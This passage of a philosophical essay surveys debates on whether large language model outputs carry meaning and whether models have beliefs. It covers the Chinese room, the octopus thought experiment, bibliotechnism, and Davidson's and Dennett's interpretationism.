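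A language model has a causal structure too, and a much more complicated one. Searle's argument shows at most that calling this structure a computation is not enough to give it content, which leaves open whether the structure has content. He also thinks that human beings instantiate any number of computer programs, and he doesn't conclude from this that they have no beliefs.

### The Chinese room

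Searle had argued ten years earlier, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), that even a program that really is running is not enough for understanding. He discussed a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Most people would say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained information about what happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that it literally understood the story.

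Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and can tell the symbols apart only by their shapes. Instructions in English tell him which symbols to pass out when certain others come in. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, the symbols he passes back "answers", and the instructions "the program". He knows none of this. Eventually he follows the instructions so well that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. From outside, both sets of answers are equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

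Readers of Chinese would agree on what his answers say, and the meaning of the characters is as objective as that of the Madrid sentence. Yet the man who wrote them doesn't know that they are about hamburgers. If nothing else in the room knows this either, then the answers are a clear case of text with a shared interpretation but no mental content behind it. This would refute the constitutive reading, on which shared interpretation is enough for mental content.

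The *systems reply*, which Searle heard at Berkeley, holds that the whole system understands Chinese, and that the man is only one part of it, along with the instructions, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and do the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Someone might object that he now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that if taking something in, processing it and putting something out were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too.

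The stomach is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that input, output and some program in between are enough. But having the man memorise the rules proves less than Searle supposes. He reasons that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no system inside him could. But a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, when a laptop runs a program that imitates an old games console, the game can crash while the laptop carries on working. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a similar objection in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process the man carries out Dr. Jekyll. Everyone will agree that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, he wrote, but Jekyll does, provided that the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

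McCarthy's proviso matters because the quality of the answers can't show that the process meets these conditions. Searle rightly complains that his opponents sometimes assume that good answers are enough, which is the point in dispute. But he can't show that the process fails to understand by pointing out that the man fails to understand. In a language model, the counterpart of the man is the processor that multiplies the numbers, and people who think the model believes something about Madrid don't usually think the processor does.

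According to the *robot reply*, from Yale, a computer running the program would understand if it were put in a robot with a television camera and mechanical limbs, so that it could see, walk and hammer nails. Searle points out that this concedes that thinking is not only symbol manipulation, since it adds causal relations with the outside world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes as before. This is less convincing than the original story. Those who think that a symbol can get its content from what regularly causes it will say that the symbol for a hamburger now represents hamburgers, whatever the man inside knows. Searle's answer again assumes that any understanding must be the man's.

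Searle does give behaviour some weight as evidence. He agrees that if a robot had a computer modelled on a human brain and behaved just as a person would, it would be rational, and indeed irresistible, to attribute intentional states to it, as long as nobody knew more about it. Searle would withdraw the attribution if he learned that a man inside was shuffling symbols by a rulebook. Another group of critics asked how anyone knows that other people understand Chinese, if not from their behaviour. Searle replied that his question was what people attribute to others when they attribute mental states to them, not how they know that others have such states. So he rejects the constitutive reading and accepts a version of the evidential one, on which learning how a system works can cancel the evidence from its behaviour.

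For Searle, knowing that a system runs a formal program is enough to cancel the evidence that it has mental content, and people already know this about language models. He concludes that any intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds" of the people who program them, use them and interpret their output. Someone who takes the systems reply seriously will not find this decisive, because an account of neurons firing doesn't cancel the evidence that a person has beliefs. Searle accepts that some machines think, since he counts people as machines, and he allows that a Martian with a different chemistry might think too. He denies only that anything could think solely because it runs the right program.

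### Coloured dots

Benzon applied similar ideas to language models in March 2023, in comments on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He then reposted two of the comments on the online forum LessWrong as *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)* (2023). At the time, he thought language models contain no meaning because the texts they learn from contain none. He held that meaning exists only in the heads of people who know the language. If texts had meaning inside them, he argued, people could read languages they had never learned.

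Benzon imagined replacing every word in a body of text with a coloured dot, giving each distinct word its own colour. A transformer trained on the strings of dots would end up just like a language model, except that its prompts and outputs would be dots. Nobody looking at them would see any meaning. If someone replaced the dots with the corresponding words, a person could read the result, because the reader's brain would supply the meanings. Real language models work in a similar way, since they handle each token as an arbitrary number.

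A commenter called B333 replied that the dots would still carry a lot of information about reality. Because people ride horses and not the reverse, "The man rode the horse" is a likelier sentence than "The horse rode the man", and the corresponding strings of dots would differ in likelihood too. Benzon answered that, apart from the speaker's intention, a word's meaning has two sides. *Relationality* is how the word relates to other words, as "oak" relates to "tree". *Adhesion* is what links the concept to the world, as the taste of salt does for "salt". In his view, language models have only relationality. He later said that the two correspond roughly to inferential and referential meaning.

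That commenter, who writes as gjm, replied with a thought experiment in which people much like us, on another world and with no knowledge of ours, receive everything ever written in English, without pictures. According to gjm, thousands of them working for years could decode most of it. They would notice that the writing uses a small set of symbols, in groups separated by spaces. Page numbers would give them the numerals, and tables of primes and other mathematical texts would give them "number" and "odd". A formula for an inverse-square law would suggest that the surrounding text was about gravity, which would help them decode "planet", "year" and "day", and then perhaps "summer" and "winter". They might still get some things wrong, such as swapping left and right throughout because they had no diagram.

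In support, gjm mentioned Redactle, an online game in which players see a Wikipedia article with nearly all the words hidden and have to work out its title. In about 80 per cent of games, gjm could do so without guessing any words that were not in the title. Benzon objected that there was too much "hand waving" in the story, and asked how these people would identify the word for apple if their world had no apple trees.

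Benzon is right to doubt the details, but the basic point about information doesn't depend on them. Let $X$ be some fact about the world, such as who rides whom, and let $T$ be the text. The mutual information $I(X;T)$ measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If $c$ is the rule that swaps words for dots, then

$$I(X;c(T)) = I(X;T)$$

because anyone who had the rule could reverse it and recover the text. This equation holds even if nobody ever does. The information is therefore observer-independent, like the structure of the vault circuit, and hiding the words removes none of it. Benzon's point about foreign languages only shows that people need to know a code to get at what is there. As gjm told him, he never explained why meaning in a text would have to be visible to people who don't know the language.

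The strangers' knowledge of our world would also have to come from the books. If their own planet turns 90 times in its year and they learned from the books that ours turns about 365 times, they couldn't have got this from their own experience. But they would need their experience of sunrises and years to work out what the books were about. A language model has no comparable experience when its training begins. So the thought experiment supports the claim that text carries a lot of information about the world, but it doesn't show that text alone can give a learner thoughts about the world.

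In his reply to Floridi's letter, Searle says that all information depends on conscious minds, and that the information in books and computers is observer-relative. That may well be true of what a book says, but it isn't true of statistical information, which a thermometer carries even if nobody reads it. Such information is not yet content *for* the system that carries it, and a corpus full of it, or a model trained on that corpus, could lack beliefs just as a thermometer does. Whether a language model also uses this information to represent the world depends partly on its internal states.

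The other argument from gjm is harder to answer. Physicists at CERN measure the mass of the Higgs boson, their results pass through many people, and eventually gjm says that the Higgs boson is much heavier than the proton. In a second case, the results end up in a model's training data and the model outputs the same sentence. Both chains begin with the equipment at CERN, and everything after that is words, so it is unclear why only the first should count as contact with the world. Benzon replied that if nobody reads the model's output, it isn't connected to anything. This is a weak reply, because the chain from the experiment to the sentence exists whether or not anyone reads the output. He might have replied instead that gjm has held heavy things, and so understands "heavier" through the senses.

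But even gjm, who thought a language model's sentences often mean something, did not think anything in the model was mind-like enough for *it* to mean something by them. So the two disagreed about whether the output has meaning, and neither was defending step 4.

By 31 March, Benzon was considering a different position, which he credits to the discussion with gjm and to Searle's passage about the calculator. In *MORE on the issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)* he applies to meaning what Searle had said about computation. On this view, the physical changes in the machine are meaningful, but only relative to an "actual or possible consciousness" that can interpret them. He infers that whether a model's language is meaningful "is up to us", and he treats this as a question of whether people trust it. He says he mostly trusts ChatGPT.

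If every possible interpreter counted, a sentence would mean almost anything, much as the wall would run every program. Someone could use "Madrid is the capital of Spain" as a code for "Attack at dawn". If only interpreters who know English count, the sentence has its usual meaning, but then the individual reader doesn't decide what it means. Trust is also a poor guide to meaning, since Amanda Guinzburg understood ChatGPT's assurances even though they were false.

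### A scribe who cannot read

Benzon also separates meaning from consciousness. He sees no evidence that language models are conscious, but he thinks their output can still be meaningful. In his view, consciousness depends on the nature of the physical process, while meaning depends on how faithfully the process does what people need it to do. He suggests that having the right physical material might matter for consciousness but not for meaning.

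In *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, Krzanowski (2025) asks whether a language model would understand its output if it were conscious. In his example, a person copies Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. She is awake, sees the signs and draws each one on purpose, but she can't read her copy, though an Egyptologist could. Krzanowski concludes that being conscious and acting deliberately are not enough to give someone the content of the signs she produces.

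The copyist is a clearer case than the Chinese room, because there is no larger system that might understand the text. Several Egyptologists could independently give the same translation of her page, and their agreement would be no evidence of what she believes. But she is also less like a chatbot, because she only reproduces an inscription that somebody else composed, as a photocopier could. She can't respond in hieroglyphs to a new question, whereas a language model can respond to new questions in English. Her case shows that someone can produce a meaningful text without grasping what it means, but not that something can keep composing suitable replies without understanding them.

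Her consciousness also has some content. She presumably believes she is drawing an owl, and she can be wrong if the bird is really a vulture. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality, who trace all aboutness to experience, can therefore accept everything Krzanowski says about her. They would say that her experience gives her thoughts about shapes and birds, but that she must learn Egyptian to have thoughts about what the signs mean.

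Krzanowski also argues against the view that a language model inherits meaning from the meaningful text it learns from. He says that a model trained on grammatical nonsense would produce fluent nonsense just as readily, and could not tell the difference. This shows that fluency is poor evidence of understanding. But a model trained on nonsense would have no particular tendency to name Madrid when asked for the capital of Spain, so the two models would differ in the kind of information that B333 and gjm were discussing. Krzanowski thinks a model would also need a commitment to the truth of what it represents, so that its states could be correct or incorrect for the model itself. He says that current designs have no mechanism for this, but he doesn't rule out that a sufficiently complex system could have one.

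## How outputs can have meaning without a mind behind them

The copyist's page of hieroglyphs means something, although she can't read it, because whoever composed the inscription knew Egyptian. The meaning of a chatbot's sentences is harder to explain this way. People have written "Madrid is the capital of Spain" many times, but chatbots also produce sentences nobody has written before, and readers understand those just as easily. Several philosophers have tried to explain where the meaning of these new sentences comes from without attributing a mind to the model. Others think the sentences are meaningless if the model has no mind.

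### Meaning inherited from human text

In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop a view they call *bibliotechnism*, which builds on work by the psychologist Alison Gopnik. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. It passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions. Any meaning in its output must therefore be *derivative*, meaning that it depends on the meaning of something an agent wrote. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare" in a manuscript, the word on that page has *basic* meaning. The same word in a printed copy refers to the poet because a chain of causes connects it to the manuscript. Nobody has to supervise the chain, so if a page blew into a faulty photocopier and the machine copied it by accident, the words on the copy would still refer to Shakespeare.

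A language model doesn't copy whole pages, so Lederman and Mahowald first consider a much simpler program, the n-gram model. It generates each word by sampling from the words that followed the previous $n-1$ words in its training text. Suppose the training text is two sentences, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" and "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal", twelve words in all.

If $n = 1$, the program ignores what came before and draws each word at random from the twelve. Four of the words in the Madrid sentence occur twice in the training text, and "Madrid" and "Spain" occur once each. The chance that six draws will produce the sentence is

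$$\frac{1}{12} \times \left(\frac{2}{12}\right)^4 \times \frac{1}{12} = \frac{1}{186{,}624}$$

Lederman and Mahowald think that each word the program draws has derivative meaning because the program copied it from a meaningful word, so its "Madrid" refers to Madrid. But they don't think the whole string means anything, even in the rare cases when the words come out in the right order, because the order is a fluke. They compare such a string to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence.

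If $n = 2$, each word depends only on the one before it. After "Madrid", the program always continues "is the capital of", then picks "Spain" or "Portugal" with equal probability. That choice depends only on "of", so nothing connects the city to the country. Lederman and Mahowald's example is "Shakespeare wrote plays", in which only "wrote" links the other two words. They judge that longer sentences from such a program probably don't mean anything as wholes. In the two-sentence text, "Madrid" can influence the last word only once $n$ reaches 6, but by then the program is reproducing its training text word for word, so its output has meaning for the same reason a photocopy does.

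A language model composes new sentences in which even words that are far apart fit together. To explain how such sentences could inherit meaning, Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name chosen at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This sentence is false but meaningful, even if nobody has thought it before, because the program reliably preserves the grammatical structure of the original. But grammar alone is not enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald propose that the model must instead pass on *intelligibility*. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand it in line with the conventions of English.

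They offer a rough test of whether a program passes on a feature of text. Its output should reliably have the feature when its input does, and lack it when its input does. Language models seem to pass, because they nearly always produce intelligible sentences and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. So on this view the Madrid sentence is meaningful, and would be even if it had never appeared in the training data.

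The test has no sharp cutoff. In the two-sentence example, the program with $n = 2$ also passes, since "Madrid is the capital of Portugal" is intelligible. With more text to learn from, such a program would soon produce nonsense, while a language model would not. Lederman and Mahowald say that the test is neither necessary nor sufficient, and they present their verdicts on the simple programs as matters of judgment. They also doubt that inheritance can account for names a model invents.

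### Selecting a word

Stone and Stojnić start from three claims that can't all be true: chatbot talk is meaningful, meaningful talk requires communicative intentions, and chatbots don't have communicative intentions. Sceptics reject the first claim, and Cappelen and Dever reject the third. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, for humans as well as chatbots.

Their main evidence is slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She will lose the point, even if everyone can tell it was a slip. Her word "rats" meant rats, although she didn't intend to use it.

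Stone and Stojnić explain what determines which word a speaker has used, if her intention doesn't. English has two words spelled "racket". The one for sports equipment goes back through French to Arabic, and the one for a loud noise began as an imitation of the sound. On their account, a speaker has used the sports word if the process that produced her utterance selected that item from her mental lexicon, and if a chain of earlier uses connects the item to the word's origin. This selection is automatic and unconscious, which is why it sometimes goes wrong. A wave that happens to leave the shape of "Spain" on a beach hasn't produced a word, because the process involves no such selection.

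Some argue that a language model selects words. In its training text, "racket" sometimes appears near "tennis" and "serve", and sometimes near "din" and "banging". The model predicts better if it treats these occurrences differently, so training pushes their vectors apart. The training text also connects the model to generations of English speakers. Once the model has selected a word, the word has its ordinary meaning without any further mental act. So Claude's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a true English sentence.

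On the philosopher David Lewis's standard account of convention, people who take part in a convention coordinate with each other intentionally. Stone and Stojnić don't claim that chatbots do this. They think it is enough that chatbots act in accord with the conventions. People can count the output of a chess program as moves in chess, even though the program isn't intentionally following the rules.

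Pronouns are a harder case, because many philosophers think "she" refers to whoever the speaker has in mind. If so, a chatbot's pronouns would refer to nobody. Stone and Stojnić reply that linguistic rules determine the reference, and they cite an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake, as though the speaker had called Reagan "her", even though they could easily work out that the speaker meant Thatcher. When two clauses draw a parallel, a pronoun in the object position seems to refer to the object of the earlier clause, whatever the speaker intended.

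### Borrowing a name

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod, 2024) separates theories of how mental states get their content from theories of how words get theirs. Grindrod doubts that a model that has only been pretrained meets the usual conditions for mental content, but argues that this does not show that its outputs are meaningless. Words belong to a system that existed before any particular speaker, and using that system may require less than having thoughts does.

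One theory Grindrod uses comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Evans held that a community has a *naming practice* for each name, which is a shared body of information associated with whatever the name refers to. Some of the information may be false. *Producers* deal directly with the thing named, can recognise it, and add to the information. *Consumers* rely on information that has reached them from others. People who live in Madrid are producers in the practice for "Madrid", and someone who has only read about the city is a consumer. Everyone alive today is only a consumer in the practice for "Aristotle", but people can still use the name to refer to him.

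On this picture, a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. It has evidently stored a lot of the relevant information. For example, researchers have had some success in getting even early models to identify the names in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" as standing for a person, a place and an organisation. So the model's "Madrid" refers to Madrid only because other speakers have been there. If all the producers vanished, the model could not keep the practice of using the name connected to the city.

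Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because many names have more than one bearer. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later events, such as how the conversation continues, might determine which bearer a name referred to. This changes Evans's theory considerably, and Grindrod acknowledges that the proposal needs much more work.

The other theory is Ruth Millikan's. She holds that words and sentence types survive because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers. The function of a declarative sentence, for instance, is to give hearers true beliefs, which it does by corresponding to a state of affairs. A particular use of the sentence can have this function even if it fails to produce a belief, just as a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. The use has the function if that function helps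 to explain why someone or something reproduced the words on that occasion.

If an ant happens to trace a sentence in the sand, the functions of the words don't explain why it made those marks. They also explain very little about the output of a program with $n = 2$, which responds only to the previous word. Grindrod argues that pretraining makes a language model sensitive to the factors that led people to use words as they did, so a word's function helps explain why the model produces it. On this view, the Madrid sentence belongs to the same lineage as similar sentences in geography books. How good this explanation is presumably depends on how much the model has learned about why people use words, so it might be better for some sentences than for others.

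### What the designers wanted

Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, thinks that a chatbot's words have meaning because of its designers' intentions. He imagines that he and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account and get automatic messages from the same bank. "Message for SAMUEL" refers to one of them, though nobody at the bank was thinking of either. It refers because of the purpose for which the bank and its customers set up the arrangement. Likewise, when Wheeler's thermostat displays 70.3 °F, it displays a truth, because its designers made it to do that. ChatGPT's designers built it to give true and relevant answers, so its sentence about Madrid is true, and would have been false if it had named Barcelona instead.

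Wheeler responds to the philosopher Steffen Koch, who argued in 2025 that names in a model's output refer because training connects the model to a chain of earlier speakers. According to Wheeler, training uses people's posts only as data about sequences of words, much as someone could count how often "and" occurs in Kant's works without caring what Kant meant. But a count of "and" discards nearly everything about how Kant used his words, whereas a model that discarded how people use "Madrid" couldn't answer the question about Spain. Wheeler also cites ChatGPT's own description of how it works, but he grants that ChatGPT can't introspect, so this is weak support on a disputed point.

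He also accepts that history matters. If an exact duplicate of a language model came into existence by accident, without training on human text, he says its outputs would not be truths. On his view, then, the designers' intentions succeed only because the designers had people's writing to work with.

Lederman and Mahowald raise a problem for explanations of this kind. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable various sentences are, and another builds an identical model to serve as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's outputs meant anything. Stone and Stojnić add that the engineers of a traditional weather-report program decide how to put each kind of data into words, whereas nobody decides this for a chatbot. Wheeler could answer that nobody chose a thermostat's reading of 70.3 either. But the thermostat's designers chose what its displays stand for, while ChatGPT's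 designers relied on the meanings words already have in English. Their intentions might explain why a false answer counts as a malfunction, but they don't explain why "Madrid" is a name for Madrid.

### The octopus

In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment that still shapes this debate. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen what the messages are about, but it becomes very good at predicting how one of the islanders will reply. Then it cuts the cable and replies in his place. This works well for small talk. One day a bear attacks the other islander, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help her.

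Bender and Koller took meaning to be a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They argued that the octopus couldn't learn this relation because it had access only to the *form* of the messages. They concluded that training a model only to predict text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" (quoted in Grindrod).

The story's prediction about performance has turned out to be wrong. Chatbots now give sensible answers to questions about bears and sticks, partly because they learn from far more text than two islanders could send each other. But giving a sensible answer doesn't show that a system has connected "bear" with bears. Grindrod replies that statistical learning can pick up features that aren't explicit in the data. In an early, well-known model, the step from "man" to "woman" was roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", though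 nobody had labelled any of these words by gender. This is evidence against the claim that form reveals nothing about meaning, but it doesn't show that the model had connected "queen" with queens.

Bender and Koller also asked what a system can learn, a separate question from what its outputs mean. If the octopus sends "Great idea!" over the cable, Stone and Stojnić could say that the words have their usual English meaning. The islander would have interpreted them correctly, even though she would be wrong about who sent them and whether anyone admired her idea.

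### The case that outputs mean nothing

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that a reader can interpret a language model's outputs correctly only within a pretence that they have literal meaning, because literal meaning requires intentions that language models can't have.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, a speaker called Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and what she says seems to depend on which she intends. Suppose she thinks she sees an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They will naturally think she has said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determines what she said, even when her listeners have every reason to understand her differently.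 It would also be odd for Sita to say the sentence if she couldn't tell which kind of bat it was.

They extend the point to all words, including unambiguous ones. Sounds and marks could have infinitely many interpretations, and only conventions determine which one they have. But something must also determine which conventions a speaker is using. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English and may be about a car in British English. Speakers rarely think about which conventions they are using, so the relevant intentions are usually *implicit*. Sita associates two concepts with the word "bat". If a thought containing her concept of the animal leads her to say the sentence, that is enough for her to intend the animal.

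A natural objection is that people often use words they know little about. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Her claim is false, because Gödel proved this, but she has still referred to Peano. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use a case like this to suggest that a language model could likewise refer by picking up names from a community that uses them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that deferring to a community in this way also requires an implicit intention. Lucy acquired a concept of Peano from the website, and this concept explains why she uses his name. If she later called her pet aardvark "Peano", a different concept would explain her use of the name.

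Deference also depends on an intention, but it is someone else's. Sita might overhear the remark about the bat and report that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, without knowing which kind. Her report then means whichever kind the original speaker intended. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people rarely use ambiguous words this way.

They give several reasons to think that models lack even implicit intentions. Developers can train the same kind of network on protein structures or brain scans, so nothing in the network's design identifies its data as language. The network is trained to predict tokens, many of which are not meaningful units. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers some facts about the subway and puts them into words, whereas a model calculates which token is likely to come next.

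They also say that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the initial vector, since attention soon gives "bat" a different vector in a sentence about cricket than in one about caves. Their other arguments don't depend on this mistake. Two different vectors could help a model predict different sets of words without either vector being about bats.

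### How readers could still learn something

People learn a lot from a language model's outputs, which may seem mysterious if the outputs mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with what they call *ersatz* meaning. Someone who finds an ant's trail in the shape of a sentence can't help reading it. In effect, she pretends that a competent speaker of English wrote it, though she will readily admit that the trail has no meaning.

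Readers treat a chatbot's output in the same way. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot produces "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, there is no fact about whether "bat" here refers to the animal or to sports equipment. But the answer is relevant and true on the first interpretation and obviously false on the second. The user chooses the first because it is likely to give her the most knowledge, and she learns that some mammals can fly.

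The Madrid sentence works similarly. Iowa also has a town called Madrid. On their view, nothing about the output makes it refer to the Spanish city rather than the town, but a reader who wants to know the capital of Spain has good reason to take it as referring to the city.

This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why the pretence works so often. People who took their geography from ant trails would soon make mistakes. The obvious explanation is that people used "Madrid" in regular ways in the training text, and the model's outputs preserve those regularities. Stone and Stojnić think much the same history gives the words their real meaning.

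Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that something can be useful to readers without being a sentence. Lederman and Mahowald describe a frog that has evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak happens to sound like "rain". An English speaker could use the croak to forecast the weather, but the frog wouldn't have said anything in English. The comparison is limited, though, because the frog's croak has no historical connection to the English word.

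Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reject the view that outputs inherit their meaning. They imagine a language with English's grammar and word patterns but wildly different meanings. A model trained on it would have the same weights and produce the same strings, so they conclude that models aren't really sensitive to intelligibility. But speakers of this other language would understand both the training text and the outputs, so both are still intelligible. A photocopier would also make the same marks if the words in a book had meant something else, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, because copying preserves the meaning of the original. The open question is whether composing new sentences can preserve enough of that meaning.

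### Does selecting a word take an intention?

Stone and Stojnić don't discuss Sita's cases, but their account can handle the one in which she mistakes a cricket bat for an animal. She selected the word for the animal, so what she said was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye want this verdict, and it doesn't depend on any intention about her listeners.

The quiz contestant's slip is a harder case for the view that intentions are necessary, because she said "rats" but intended to say "cats". Hattiangadi and Schoubye might answer that she at least intended to speak English, and that English then gives "rats" its meaning. But then it seems that someone can say a particular thing without intending to say it.

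Another of Stone and Stojnić's examples is less convincing. A doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to her child but sends it to a nurse by mistake. The nurse carries out a medical test and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to say the nurse was under an illusion of meaning. But the doctor did intend something by her words, so their opponents can say the message was about a school test and the nurse misunderstood it.

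The two sides are closer than they look. Both think that something inside Sita selects one of the two words "bat". For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, her concept of the animal does this, and that concept is about animals. When Stone and Stojnić describe human speech, they too say that an item in the mental lexicon is connected to a concept, but what they think matters is the item's role in producing the utterance and its history. In a language model, the counterpart of the item is a pattern in the network that reflects how people have used the word. A critic could object that, without a concept, the model has only sorted occurrences of a string. They would reply that people constantly pass on words they barely understand. (Lucy doesn't know much about Peano.)

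For simple sentences, Stone and Stojnić have the stronger argument, since slips show that a person's words can mean something she never intended. But ambiguous pronouns remain a problem for them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Readers would usually take "she" to be Maya, but it could be Sita if she is very short-sighted. Stone and Stojnić can say that the example has several possible structures, each of which determines who "she" is, but they would still need to explain what gives a model's output one structure rather than another.

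### A dilemma

Together, these authors' positions suggest a dilemma for anyone who wants to infer mental content from shared understanding, though none of them makes quite this argument. Either an output can have meaning only if the system that produced it has mental states, or it can have meaning without them.

Stone and Stojnić, and also Grindrod, think a language model's output can have meaning without a mind behind it. If they are right, readers may agree about the Madrid sentence because they have all understood it correctly. But the sentence would mean the same if the model had no beliefs, so the readers' agreement doesn't show that the model has any.

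If a model's sentence has meaning only when the model has the right mental states, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye think, then readers can't know that the sentence has meaning unless they know that the model has those states. Readers' agreement shows only that the sentence *seems* to mean something, and it would seem to mean the same thing if those states were absent. Arguing that the model must have intentions because its output is meaningful would therefore assume the conclusion.

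The dilemma remains even if "meaning" covers two things. Grindrod ends by suggesting something like this division, drawing on Eliot Michaelson and Ethan Nowak, who distinguish what a speaker has in mind from what is publicly accessible. The public meaning can exist without mental states, and readers can't establish what the speaker has in mind just by agreeing about the public meaning.

The dilemma is less damaging if readable output is only supposed to be evidence of a mind. Suppose first that meaning doesn't require a mind. Playing chess doesn't require one either, since programs do it. Yet in 1850 a well-played game of chess by post was excellent evidence of a person at the other end, because no machine could have played it. Whether something is evidence of a mind depends on what else could have produced it, not on whether a mind is part of its definition.

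Stone and Stojnić imagine three chatbots that hold the same conversation. One relies on human-like intelligence, one finds passages written by people and stitches them together by simple rules, and one works like today's language models. On their view, the words mean the same in all three cases, so a reader can't tell from the meaning of the conversation which chatbot she is using. But the second chatbot, which could easily find a passage that names the capital of Spain, would probably struggle with a long exchange about a problem nobody had written about. A good reply in that exchange would be evidence that she isn't using the second chatbot, but it wouldn't by itself settle whether a system like today's models has beliefs.

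Suppose that meaning does require mental states. An archaeologist who finds a bone with evenly spaced scratches can't yet say that they record anything, because they might be tooth marks. But she doesn't have to find out separately that someone made them on purpose. The even spacing is itself some evidence of this, and she can describe the spacing without assuming that the scratches have meaning. Similarly, a reader can note that a chatbot's outputs fit the questions remarkably well when read as English, and ask what explains this. It would be too strict to demand that the reader establish the model's intentions first.

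A reader might explain a model's outputs by attributing intentions to it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would instead explain them by the model's training on an enormous amount of text written by people who did have intentions. Other readers' agreement about what the words say wouldn't help her choose between the two explanations, since both predict it. An interpretationist would object that comparing them this way wrongly treats the model's beliefs as hidden causes of its behaviour.

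## The view that being interpretable is what having a mind consists in

Interpretationists hold that a system believes, for example, that Madrid is the capital of Spain if and only if ascribing this belief to it, along with many other beliefs and some desires, explains its behaviour well. If they are right, being interpretable in the relevant way is what having a mind consists in, rather than evidence of having one. So it matters a great deal what has to be interpretable, and by whom.

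### Interpreting a stranger

In his 1973 paper "Radical Interpretation", the philosopher Donald Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker whose language she doesn't know, without a dictionary or a bilingual friend. Suppose the speaker, Kurt, says "Es regnet." She could work out what he meant if she knew what he believed, and vice versa, but at first she knows neither.

Davidson's interpreter first notes which sentences Kurt holds true, and when. If he holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him and rarely at other times, she has some evidence that the sentence means that it is raining. But she can draw this inference only if she assumes that Kurt is usually right about the weather. Otherwise the sentence could mean that it is dry, and Kurt could be wrong every time. The assumption that a speaker is mostly right and fairly consistent is called the *principle of charity*.

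Davidson thought charity was more than a useful rule of thumb, because a creature that nobody could interpret as mostly right would have no beliefs at all. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, quote his remark that "belief is in its nature veridical", and explain that on his view someone can be wrong about some things only if they are right about many others. For example, a tourist can wrongly believe that Barcelona is the capital of Spain only if she knows enough else, such as that Spain is a country, for her belief to be about Spain.

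People who read the Madrid sentence on a screen already know English, so unlike Davidson's radical interpreter, they can understand it without first finding a pattern in the model's behaviour. A radical interpreter would have to find out how the model's outputs vary with its inputs, and she would have much less evidence than she does with Kurt, because she and a chatbot can't look at the same rain.

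### Predicting by ascribing beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached belief through prediction. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, describes Dennett's three predictive strategies, or stances. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts a system's behaviour from the laws of physics, which is hopeless in practice for anything complicated. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the system will do what it was designed or evolved to do, as people do when they rely on an alarm clock. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and needs, and predicts that it will act accordingly. For example, a thirsty animal that can see a pool will probably walk towards it, unless it also believes that a predator is beside the pool.

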